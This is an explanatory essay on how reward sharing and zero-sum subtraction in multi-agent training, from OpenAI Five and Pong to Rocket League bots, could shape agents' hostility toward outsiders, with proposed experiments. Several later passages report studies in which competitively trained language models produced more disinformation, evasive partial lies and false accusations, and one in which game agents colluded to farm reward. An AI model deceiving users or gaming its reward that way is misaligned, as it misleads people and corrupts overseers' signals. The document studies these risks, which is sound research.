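Some moves by OpenAI Five's heroes, such as healing an ally or chasing an enemy away from creeps, at first affected only one side's raw rewards. But subtracting the opposing team's rewards turned every gain in one team's raw rewards into an equal loss for the other, so the heroes never faced a choice as clear-cut as the one between the two pools.

The rules of the game had a similar effect, because a healed ally could return to the fight and only one team could win. Any move that made a hero's own team better off in the long run left the enemy worse off. When a hero healed an ally at τ = 1, either concern for the ally or a wish to defeat the enemy would have led it to do so.

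## What happened when others changed whose reward counts?

OpenAI never published a training run in which it changed how much the enemy's reward counted. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues at the University of Tartu had already varied this in a much simpler game, Pong. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), they trained pairs of agents and turned them from rivals into partners by changing a single number.

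### Pong with nine reward settings

In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth across a screen, and a player who misses the ball loses the point. Tampuu and colleagues always gave that player −1 and gave the other player a reward s, which they set to nine values from 1 down to −1.

This number works like the subtraction in OpenAI's formula. Suppose missing the ball earns a raw reward of −1 and nothing else earns anything. Each agent's final reward is then

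r_i = ρ_i − s·ρ_j,

where ρ_j is the other player's raw reward. At s = 1, this is OpenAI's formula for teams of one. At s = 0, an agent has no stake in what happens to the other player. At s = −1, every miss costs both players 1 point, so they are in effect teammates with fully shared rewards.

Each agent had its own neural network, which learned from the picture on the screen. After training, each pair played ten games, with these average results:

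| Reward for scoring (s) | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The players often bounced the ball off the top and bottom walls at s = 1, but hit it almost straight across at s = −1. In some rallies both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball horizontally between them. This position made mistakes less likely because the agents occasionally moved at random, and at the edge a random move could push a paddle in only one direction.

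Long rallies appeared only at −0.75 and −1. At −0.5, where the scorer already lost half a point for scoring, rallies were still slightly shorter than between full rivals. The change might appear at a different value in another experiment, because these results seem to come from one trained pair per setting. Rally length also varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of more than 500 hits at the two lowest settings, because a pair sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely and sometimes missed it.

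The serving times are closer to OpenAI's concern. After each point, the player who scored had to press a button to put the ball back in play. At s = 0 and below, the agents learned not to press it, and the game restarted only when one of their random moves pressed it by chance, after roughly 400 frames. This makes sense because at these settings a new point could bring them only a negative reward or none.

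OpenAI wanted to prevent outcomes like this, in which both sides do better by avoiding the contest. The Pong agents reached it without any agreement, even though each player had a separate network. But they were avoiding losses, while the peaceful Dota teams imagined earlier would be collecting income.

The agents should arguably have stopped serving at a higher value of s. Between equal players, a point is worth (s − 1)/2 on average, which is negative for every s below 1. An agent with accurate estimates would therefore avoid serving even at s = 0.75, unless the server had an advantage. But Tampuu and colleagues found that their agents overestimated future rewards. At s = 1, the networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations, when the correct value for equal players is about zero. If they overestimated by the same amount at the other settings, the error would cancel the average loss exactly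 at s = 0, where the agents stopped serving. The match may be a coincidence, but Tampuu and colleagues also suggest that more accurate estimates could produce cooperation at higher values of s.

### Tencent's agents for Honor of Kings

The Chinese company Tencent has trained agents for its game *Honor of Kings*, which is the same type of game as Dota 2. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe an agent for one-on-one matches in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They write that OpenAI's reward inspired their own, and they make it zero-sum by subtracting the opponent's reward.

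With only one hero on each side there is nobody to share with, so team spirit has no effect and only the subtraction remains. It is also much stronger than in OpenAI Five early in training. OpenAI's formula spreads the subtraction over five enemies, so a hero with no team spirit gives up at most 0.2 points to take one from an enemy. With a single opponent, the limit is a full point from the start. For teams of n heroes it is

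1 / (n − (n − 1)·τ),

which gives 1 for one hero, 0.33 for three and 0.2 for five at τ = 0. At τ = 1 it is 1 for teams of any size.

A year later, Tencent's *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described an agent for the full five-on-five game. The table compares some of its weights with those of the one-on-one agent and OpenAI Five.

| Event | OpenAI Five | Tencent, one-on-one | Tencent, five-on-five |
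|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining gold, per unit | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Gaining experience, per point | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Change in own health, from none to full | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Helping an ally to kill an enemy hero | none | none | 1 |
| Damaging an enemy hero | none | none | 0.3 |
| Last hit | −0.16 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The one-on-one agent kept even OpenAI's negative weight for kills. In games against a leading professional player of mages, heroes that fight with spells, the agent collected about 853 gold and 900 experience a minute, worth 14.0 points under its weights. The professional's income was worth 8.0 points a minute, so subtracting it would leave the agent with 6.0.

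The 2020 paper on the agent for teams of five lists the reward weights in detail but doesn't mention team spirit or subtracting the enemy team's rewards. The developers may have kept the subtraction without saying so, since the paper builds on the one-on-one system. If the list is complete, they replaced both with specific rewards for helping allies and harming enemies.

When two heroes wear down an enemy together, the one who lands the final blow earns 1 point for the kill and the other earns 1 point for the assist, so stealing the kill gains a hero only the extra gold and experience. Under OpenAI's formula, only complete sharing removed the incentive to steal kills. Assist points go only to heroes who took part, so an ally's kill across the map adds no noise to anyone else's reward.

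Designers who reward each kind of help separately have to think of every kind in advance. The 2020 list, for example, has no reward for healing an ally and no direct reward for keeping an enemy away from gold. OpenAI's formula automatically rewards any move that raises an ally's raw reward or lowers an enemy's.

The 2020 paper also reports a different way to reduce noise. During training, the part of the system that estimates future reward could see enemies that were hidden from the heroes. It also made separate estimates for five groups of rewards, such as farming and attacking buildings. Both changes gave the agents higher ratings than OpenAI's method of estimating reward did. Better estimates also remove some of the noise from allies' rewards, so they should let agents share rewards earlier in training, though the paper doesn't test that.

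Both agents were very strong. The one-on-one agent beat five professionals in best-of-five matches, losing one game in total, and won 2,096 of 2,100 games against skilled members of the public. The team agent won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 games against top-ranked players. A professional coach called the way it divided resources "a bit weird but effective".

These results don't show whether changing the reward helped, because neither paper compared a shared reward with an individual one, or a zero-sum reward with one that wasn't. In their ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system, Ye and colleagues removed parts of the network and changed how training games began and ended. The 2020 paper compared training schedules, reward estimates, learning algorithms and ways of choosing heroes. The one-on-one agent shows that developers could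 reuse OpenAI's recipe successfully in another game, but not that they needed it.

### Rocket League bots

Rocket League is a video game in which cars play football, usually in teams of one to three. Hobbyists train bots for it with RLGym, an open-source toolkit, and some have copied OpenAI's formula directly. They rarely publish measurements, but they have trained many more systems with these rewards than OpenAI did, and they describe what goes wrong.

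In the student project *RL2* (2025), some agents showed the behaviour that OpenAI's subtraction was meant to prevent. Agents earned reward for touching the ball, and a training game ended only when someone scored or nobody had touched the ball for 30 seconds. In some games, both agents just kept touching the ball to collect as much reward as possible. The developers also report that agents played more aggressively when they were penalised for the opponent having the ball or a better position. They show this in video clips but give no counts, so it is unclear how often the agents cooperated in this way or how far the penalty prevented it.

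The most detailed advice comes from Zealan's *RLGym PPO Guide*, whose author also created the fast simulator that many of these bots train in. RLGym's official tutorial, *Training an Agent*, is an adaptation of it. Zealan's code calculates

r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·A − k·B,

which is OpenAI's formula with one extra setting, k, for the strength of the subtraction. It is normally 1.

When k is below 1, the rewards no longer sum to zero, and the two teams together keep a fraction 1 − k of what they earn. Even a small k can be enough to stop teams from farming peacefully. In the earlier Farm/Attack example, a team facing a farming enemy gets 4 − 4k if it farms and 3 if it attacks, so attacking is better when k exceeds 0.25. OpenAI subtracted the full enemy average (k = 1), which is four times that threshold. The threshold will differ in real games, but a designer who wants to avoid both peaceful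 teams and excessive hostility could look for the smallest k that keeps the teams competing.

Zealan's guide recommends subtracting the opponents' share of a reward only when the reward is for something opponents ought to prevent, such as powerful shots or collecting boost, the fuel that makes cars faster. Many bots earn reward for being in the air, so that they don't forget how to jump. If that reward were zero-sum, a bot would lose reward whenever an opponent jumped, even though preventing the jump would achieve nothing.

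According to Zealan, making such rewards zero-sum adds noise and slows learning. The noise model from the section on selfish heroes also predicts this, with a larger slowdown in games with fewer players. At τ = 0, subtracting the average reward of n opponents multiplies the experience needed to learn an individual skill by 1 + 1/n, which means 20% more experience with five opponents and twice as much with one.

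Like OpenAI, the guide recommends starting team spirit very low and gradually raising it to 1. Zealan writes that without shared rewards, bots may fight their own teammates for the ball, but that too much sharing early on greatly slows learning. This supports OpenAI's one experiment less strongly than an independent replication would, because the guide gives no measurements and a developer who follows OpenAI's schedule may never try the alternatives.

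### Zero-sum rewards and passive bots

Experience with Rocket League suggests that subtracting the opponents' reward isn't enough to make bots attack, though it seemed to give OpenAI Five's heroes a reason to. Zealan writes that every good bot they had seen used zero-sum rewards at least partly, but that most bots are too passive. The best-known example is Nexto, which often gives opponents the ball and retreats to its own goal.

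Zealan suggests that passive play suits bots because they react faster than people and because attacking requires more prediction. In *Ripple*, a description of a later bot, Rolv adds that Nexto had learned to wait in goal because this worked well against copies of itself. Under zero-sum rewards, a team gains by getting ahead of its opponents, and waiting for their mistakes can be a good way to do that.

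Zealan's remedy is to make conceding a goal cost about 20% less than scoring one earns. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point and conceding costs 0.8. If a bot can take a risk that leads to a goal at one end or the other, and scores with probability p, the risk is worth

p − 0.8·(1 − p) = 1.8p − 0.8.

It raises a team's expected reward when p is above 44%, instead of 50% with equal rewards. Each goal now adds 0.2 points to the two sides' combined reward, so evenly matched teams both gain, on average, from a game with many goals.

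In Pong, a smaller reward for scoring relative to the penalty for missing generally made agents slower to start the next point. Zealan's setting makes the reward relatively larger, corresponding to s = 1.25, which is beyond the range that Tampuu and colleagues tested. In both cases, agents' willingness to compete depends on how much they gain by scoring compared with what they lose by conceding. A reward that both sides can earn together doesn't always lead to peace, because its effect depends on what they have to do to earn it. Zealan's reward, for example, isn't exactly zero-sum but still encourages attacks.

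Like OpenAI Five, Ripple shares rewards between teammates, in a way that Rolv compares to team spirit, and makes one team's gain an equal loss for the other. Before it learned from rewards, it learned to imitate about 37,000 hours of play by top human players. Rolv writes that this let it start with much sparser rewards, since it didn't need to be rewarded just for approaching the ball. Imitation might also reduce the need to begin with selfish rewards, because the bot already has the basic skills that selfish rewards help it learn. Rolv doesn't give Ripple's level of sharing or compare it with other levels.

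The community's results show that rewards of this general kind can produce good bots, but they don't show how much the rewards contributed. Rolv-Arild reports in *Necto* that the first version of the community's bot reached about Diamond rank and that its successor, Nexto, was in the top 1% of players in games of every team size. *Lucy-SKG* (2023), a paper on a rival bot, reports that Nexto used similar rewards but weighted them differently, and that it had a larger network. Either change could explain the improvement. The project's third version, Tecko, didn't improve enough, and the developers cancelled it.

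### Giving weight to everyone

So far, the agents outside one's team have counted negatively or not at all, except in cooperative Pong. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht also let them count positively. Each agent's reward is

ψ·(own reward) + φ·(team's reward) + ω·(average reward of all agents),

where the three weights add up to 1. They call this set of weights the agent's credo.

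OpenAI's formula can take the same form. With two equal teams, the average over all ten heroes is (A + B)/2, so

(1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·A − B = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + (1 + τ)·A − 2·(A + B)/2.

A hero therefore has a weight of −2 on the average reward of all ten heroes, and its three weights add up to 0 instead of 1. If every hero gains one raw point, no hero's final reward changes, whereas under a credo every agent's reward would rise by 1. So agents with a credo can have a reason to cooperate across teams, but OpenAI's heroes at τ = 1 never have one.

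Radke and colleagues tested different credos in social dilemmas, games where individuals can gain at the group's expense. They found that neither teammates nor the whole population needed fully shared interests to do well. In two arrangements without full sharing, the population earned significantly more on average than when every agent worked for the common reward, and its members split the earnings fairly equally.

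The trade-off behind team spirit can explain why agents earned less when only the group's reward counted, since a widely shared reward carries little information about each agent's own actions. The result supports the suspicion that τ = 1 may not have been the best final setting for OpenAI Five. The evidence is indirect because these agents had no opponents and OpenAI's much larger batches averaged out more of the noise.

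A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), lets agents adjust their own credos during training, so teammates can have different ones. In preliminary results, agents that did this achieved better outcomes for the whole population. OpenAI's team chose by hand when to raise team spirit, and gave all heroes the same value. An automatic method could make these choices instead, but its users would still have to decide what the weights should achieve. If agents adjusted the weights only to increase their own raw reward, they might settle on selfish ones.

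### Agents with different attitudes to others

Psychologists call how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others their social value orientation. A competitive person wants the largest possible lead, a prosocial person wants the best result for everyone together, and an altruist wants the best result for others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues gave learning agents such orientations.

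They represent an orientation as an angle. If an agent earns r and the others earn r̄ on average, the angle of the outcome is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r).

It is 0° when only the agent earns anything, 45° when it earns as much as the others, and 90° when only the others do. Each agent has a target angle, and it loses reward in proportion to how far the outcome is from that target:

final reward = r − w·|θ_target − θ|,

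where w sets how much the target matters.

Team spirit can't express this kind of preference. Suppose an agent with one partner can choose between 6 points for itself and 2 for the partner, or 4 for each. With fully shared rewards, both options are worth the same. The first option has an angle of 18° and the second 45°, so an agent with a target of 45° chooses the equal division if w is large enough. At τ = 1, OpenAI's heroes had no reason to prefer equality and would leave one ally with nothing if the team as a whole earned more.

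McKee and colleagues compared populations in which all agents had the same orientation with mixed ones, in two games where the players' interests partly conflicted. Agents with different orientations behaved noticeably differently, and agents trained in mixed populations developed particularly general and successful policies. A later study, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), found that learning to respond to a mix of orientations sometimes helped agents deal with unfamiliar partners.

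This is a reason to reconsider OpenAI's short-lived attempt to pick team spirit at random for each game. In a mixed population, a hero would play alongside allies more selfish or more generous than itself. The benefit might appear mainly in games with new teammates, such as humans, and OpenAI doesn't report testing whether it does.

### When agents don't know who is on their side

OpenAI's heroes always knew who their enemies were, and an enemy's behaviour never changed how much its reward counted. Baker's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) removes that certainty. For each game, the training code randomly chooses how much each agent's reward depends on the rewards of the others. In a game with n agents, this is an n × n table of weights:

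r_i = T_i1·ρ_1 + T_i2·ρ_2 + … + T_in·ρ_n.

OpenAI's formula is one such table, with ten rows and ten columns. At τ = 1, the entry is 0.2 for each member of the hero's own team and −0.2 for each enemy, in every game. Baker's code draws a new table for each game and gives each agent only noisy information about it. An agent may therefore share interests with another agent without being sure of it, and the other agent may know more or less than it does.

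This uncertainty makes other agents' actions informative. If an agent helps another, that is evidence that it gains from the other's success, so it is more likely to help again and more worth helping in return. If it does harm, keeping away from it is safer. An agent that learns to use this evidence will return favours and withhold help from those who hurt it, even though it isn't rewarded for reciprocity itself.

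Baker reports that agents learned to reciprocate directly, to take account of how others had treated third parties, and to form teams that nobody had assigned. They reached better outcomes for the group than ordinary selfish agents did, both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in more complex games.

The comparison with OpenAI Five suggests that fixed hostility comes from fixed teams as well as from negative weights. An agent that meets the same allies and enemies under the same formula in every game has no reason to learn to tell which agents are worth cooperating with. Baker's agents do have a reason, because treating everyone as an enemy would often reduce their reward. But Baker's procedure changes both the weights and the agents' knowledge of them, so crediting its success to either change would require experiments that separate the two.

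### Language models in rival groups

More recently, *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a tournament with three conditions. Agents met the same partners repeatedly, competed in groups against other groups, or did both.

The idea comes from research on people, including an experiment in Papua New Guinea, which suggested that repeated meetings and a rival group promote cooperation more together than they would separately. Repeated meetings let partners reward and punish each other, and a rival group gives members a common reason to work together.

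Qwen3 from Alibaba and Phi4 from Microsoft fitted this prediction best, with especially high cooperation within their groups in the combined condition. They also had their highest rates of one-shot cooperation in that condition, meaning cooperation before an agent has any history with its partner. The effect varied in strength and consistency across models, and the study suggests that it depends on how well a model understands the tournament.

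"Super-additive" means more than that the combined condition had the highest score. Suppose repeated meetings alone raised cooperation by 10 percentage points, and group competition alone also raised it by 10. Combining them would be super-additive only if cooperation rose by more than 20 points, but a rise of 15 would be enough for the highest score of the three.

The language-model tournament also differs from the studies on Pong and Dota 2 because it did not train the models. Tampuu and colleagues trained networks from scratch under each reward, so the reward shaped what the agents learned to do. In the tournament, prompts described the game to models whose parameters stayed fixed. The study therefore measures how existing models behave when told about a rival group. It does not show which tendencies they would acquire if training repeatedly rewarded them for beating one.

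The models may also have cooperated for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. They learned from human writing that includes stories of loyalty under threat and many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so a model could recognize the situation and produce the behaviour that usually goes with it. Renaming the choices and describing the groups in neutral terms would show how much of the effect depends on these associations.

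To measure the effect of training, researchers could train copies of one language model on the same group contest, using Zealan's version of the formula. Half the copies would have individual rewards and half shared ones, and within each half, k would be 0 for some copies and 1 for others. All copies would receive the same prompts, so if those trained at k = 1 gave up more of their own points to harm the other group, the difference would come from the reward.

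## Would such agents oppose outsiders when cooperation pays?

Under OpenAI's reward, all five heroes on a team gained whenever an enemy lost points. An agent trained this way might keep harming outsiders even when both sides could benefit from cooperating. In the first Farm/Attack table, where neither team has the other's reward subtracted from its own, a team facing a farming opponent earns 4 points if it farms and 3 if it attacks. An agent that attacked out of habit would earn 1 point less and leave the other side with 4 less.

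OpenAI Five never faced a situation where cooperating with the other team paid, because the two teams' rewards always summed to zero. Both sides can gain only when the total payoff isn't fixed, which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) calls a general-sum game. The agents therefore had no chance to learn during training that cooperating with opponents can benefit both sides.

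The worry rests on three claims. The first, which the published formula confirms, is that the reward encouraged opposition to the enemy team. The second is that the policy learned a general tendency to lower outsiders' payoffs, rather than a large collection of good Dota moves. The third is that this tendency would persist in a different setting. Nobody has shown that the second or third claim is true.

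This would be hard to test because the policy could take in only observations of Dota 2 and respond only with Dota 2 actions. Researchers could change the rules so that both teams benefited from a truce, then see whether the heroes kept attacking. The heroes probably would, but the policy's observations might not reveal the change. The attacks could therefore result from missing information rather than a tendency to fight even when a truce benefits both teams.

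### How opposition could outlast the game

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider how training might produce hostile AI systems. They define spite more strictly than the earlier discussion of exchange rates did. A spiteful agent is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. By this definition, a hero that attacks only to win isn't spiteful, however much it gives up.

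They describe four ways in which training could favour spite. Spite can work as a commitment, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to fight even when fighting would hurt it. A model can learn it from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing. It can arise when an agent generalizes badly for some other reason. And if the best move usually hurts someone, an agent may learn to value hurting others for its own sake, because doing so reliably leads to reward.

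Macé and colleagues suggest that training on many zero-sum games could push agents towards spite in general. They suggest that hostility to a particular group could come from training in which agents belong to groups and either compete for scarce resources or advance according to their group's relative success. OpenAI Five's training came close to this, with fixed teams and a reward based on one team's lead over the other. But the argument is conceptual and not backed by experiments, and Macé and colleagues say that researchers still need good tests for spite.

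In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed experimentally that agents can keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue something other than what earned reward in training. They argue that this requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal that correlates with reward during training but not later. In Dota 2, weakening the enemy could be such a goal.

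In one of their experiments, an agent trained with PPO earned reward only by opening chests in a maze, and each chest required a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The agent learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed its reward.

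*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that is closer to a conflict. An agent moves around a grid, earning 1 point for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but if a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

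Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and another on games of 200 steps. They then tested both on 100 games of 200 steps, in which the agents often destroyed all the monsters. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on long games concentrated on apples. The agent trained on short games kept collecting shields for defense against monsters, although shields had never earned it points, so it collected fewer apples.

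The agent trained on short games did adjust somewhat, since its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. A third agent, trained on 100-step games, had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step games. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

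Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it generally ran straight past it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. OpenAI Five's training had no comparable variety, because it included no games in which both teams could gain by cooperating.

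An agent that learned exactly the goal OpenAI's reward specified could also be a problem. If it learned to maximize its team's lead and carried that goal into a trading game, it would reject a deal that left it behind the other side, like the player in Konrad and Morath's example who refused 40 out of 100. This wouldn't be a failure to generalize, since the agent would be doing what its training had rewarded.

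### Reasons to expect otherwise

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the inference from an agent's reward to its goal. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In its example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner argues that training methods like PPO don't produce agents that mainly value reward, and that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it.

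OpenAI Five learned through PPO, so the argument applies to it. Subtracting the enemy team's reward changed which actions PPO made more likely, but it didn't store a weight of −0.2 in the network. The network may have learned nothing more general than when to chase a weakened hero or how to defend a tower.

This removes one reason to expect hostility, but it doesn't show that hostility is absent. The computations that PPO strengthened could include something like "weaken the other team", just as the gridworld agent's apparently included "collect shields". Turner's argument also might not apply to a network that learned through PPO to adapt during play to whatever earns reward, which could then pursue reward after all. But such a network would be a less likely source of lasting hostility, because in a new game it could adapt by cooperating if that earned more reward.

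Another objection is that harm in Dota 2 is mostly a means to something else. In the worked example of a kill, the gain to the killer's own side made up 2.0 of the kill's 2.2 points of reward at τ = 0 and 0.4 of its 0.6 points at τ = 1, so that gain did most to reinforce the kill. An agent that had learned to attack for those gains would have no reason to attack without them. The experiment with the keys weakens this objection, because the keys were also only a means to something else.

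Agents may also learn to treat different partners differently. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mix of other learning agents and simple fixed strategies. They learned to identify their opponent's type during a game and respond accordingly, and they ended up cooperating. Without this variety of opponents, they defected against each other.

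That supports the idea that agents can become hostile only where hostility benefits them, but it also suggests that they need training in which telling opponents apart is useful. Baker's agents had such training, unlike OpenAI Five.

### What tests on language models have found

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that some deception learned in a game can't occur outside it. One of its examples is an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker and can mislead opponents only through its bids. OpenAI Five likewise can't oppose anyone outside Dota 2. Language models, by contrast, use text both in games and in everything else they do, so habits from one could appear in the other.

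Skills learned in competitive games carry over to some extent. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B by self-play on zero-sum games such as noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker. Training raised its average score on harder versions of those games from 11.0% to 36.1%. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models on both cooperative and competitive games and reports that they performed better in other multi-agent systems. These results measure ability, and a more capable model could treat outsiders better or worse.

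El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at conduct. They had two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that the majority preferred. Afterwards, they used another model, GPT-4o, to check messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. These are the percentages of messages in which it found any:

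| Harmful content | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 7.78 | 6.64 |

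Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The same nine rates rose when El and Zou used a second method, which trained the models to predict the simulated people's thoughts about the messages. Some relative increases look large because the starting rates were low. The largest, 188.6% for Qwen's disinformation on social media under the second method, was a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%.

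It is less clear that competition caused the increases. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, but its win rate against the untrained model was only 50.08%, so it had hardly become more competitive. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. They don't report training a model on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change came from further training of any kind.

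The study also provides little evidence about how such agents would treat outsiders. The models had no teammates, and they misled their audience rather than their competitor. El and Zou measured misconduct in the same kinds of task they had used for training, so the results don't show that it would spread to other kinds.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to OpenAI's. They trained Qwen3 models on three games in which four to six players form two teams and hide their identities. In one of them, Werewolves, the villagers have to find the werewolves among them. The models first learned to imitate the winning players in 292 games, then learned by reinforcement from winning or losing. In this second stage, the model being trained played one member of a team, copies of its earlier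 version played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team.

The researchers then tested Qwen3-4B on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the user. Outright false statements fell from 47% of conversations after the imitation stage to 31% after 240 steps of reinforcement learning. Partial lies, in which the model concealed something or gave an evasive answer, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers didn't change significantly.

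A similar change took place within the games. After 180 steps, players with a hidden role made fewer statements they knew to be false, but they accused people they knew to be innocent in 34% of speeches, up from 22% after imitation. He and colleagues suggest that the model shifted toward claims that the game's record couldn't refute. This looks like a habit carried over from a team contest to ordinary conversation, and it is the most direct evidence so far of such a transfer.

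Still, the user in AI-LieDar is not a member of a rival team. The comparison also lacks a control group given the same amount of reinforcement learning on a task without opponents, so the games may not have caused the change. By 240 steps the model had also begun to overfit, learning habits that worked only in its training games. Its win rate in three other games had dropped from 54.4% at 180 steps to 44.7%.

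He and colleagues also found that teamwork transferred better than deception. Against an opponent the model had never faced, its win rate on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, rose from 40.8% to 57.2% over the first 180 steps of reinforcement learning. Its win rate on the hidden side stayed at 37.5%. But a win rate measures whether deception succeeded, and a model can be just as willing to deceive a new opponent but fail.

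Cooperation learned in training can also carry over to a new setting. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to cooperate in one game, then placed 100 copies of it in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. A prompt encouraged the copies to exploit each other, but 91.5% of their attempted trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% for 100 copies given the same prompt without that training. Competitive behavior learned in training might also persist in a new game, even under a prompt that discourages it.

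Narrow training can also have much broader effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for wrong answers on a narrow set of questions made it misbehave more generally, and that the effect was stronger in models without safety training. The paper suggests that the reward may strengthen a pattern the model already has. In a model trained on team contests, that pattern might be that of a ruthless competitor or a good sport, and the two could treat outsiders very differently once the game is over.

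None of these studies had one setting for sharing reward within a team and another for subtracting the other team's reward. The reward He and colleagues used does both in a sense, since teammates win together and only one side can win. But their model gained nothing from an opponent's loss unless it helped its own team win. The same was true of the Dota agent trained only on wins, but not of OpenAI Five.

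### An experiment that could decide the question

The comparison suggested for language models in rival groups would supply the missing training. It would train four versions of the same model, one for each combination of team spirit (τ) and the strength of the subtraction (k) set to 0 or 1. The training game should let players earn points without fighting, as Dota 2 does, because τ and k make almost no difference to the reward when players are rewarded only for winning.

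After training, each model would play as one of three members of a team and choose between three moves. The moves give these raw payoffs:

| Move | Itself | Each of two allies | Each of three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help allies | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Harm outsiders | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Benefit everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The instructions would state the payoffs and ask the model to earn as many points as possible for itself. Benefiting everyone is then the right choice, and a model that does anything else has brought some other aim with it. If the training weights carried over completely, the moves would be worth this much to each model:

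| Training | Help allies | Harm outsiders | Benefit everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0, k = 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| τ = 1, k = 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| τ = 0, k = 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| τ = 1, k = 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The model trained with neither sharing nor subtraction would benefit everyone, the one trained only with sharing would help its allies, and both models trained with subtraction would harm outsiders. If all four chose to benefit everyone, the weights would have had no lasting effect on this kind of choice.

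A weaker effect is more likely than a complete one, and researchers could measure it by offering the model only the last two moves. Compared with benefiting everyone, harming outsiders leaves each member of the model's own team 1 point worse off and each opponent 6 points worse off. The model should choose harm only if it still puts a weight of more than 1/6 on the opponents' average loss. If it chooses harm at these payoffs but not when opponents would be only 3 points worse off, its remaining weight is between 1/6 and 1/3.

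A further test would let the model give up some of its own points to take 1 point from an opponent, which would show whether sharing rewards within the team makes hostility worse. In teams of three with k = 1, the formula makes it worthwhile to give up as much as 0.33 points at τ = 0 and 1 point at τ = 1. If models trained with sharing did give up more, the training that made them loyal to their team would also have made them more hostile to outsiders.

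The researchers could test whether a model has a lasting disposition to harm outsiders or is only responding to a familiar game by presenting the same choices in three settings: the training game with new payoffs, a neutral description, and an ordinary task such as two departments dividing a budget. A model that harms outsiders in all three has learned something more general than one that does so only in the training game.

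A test of this question needs carefully worded options. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated almost every time in a prisoner's dilemma when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". Calling the same options "Circle" and "Square" led to a mixture of choices in all four models tested. A test with labels such as "Harm outsiders" would therefore partly measure how models react to the word "harm".

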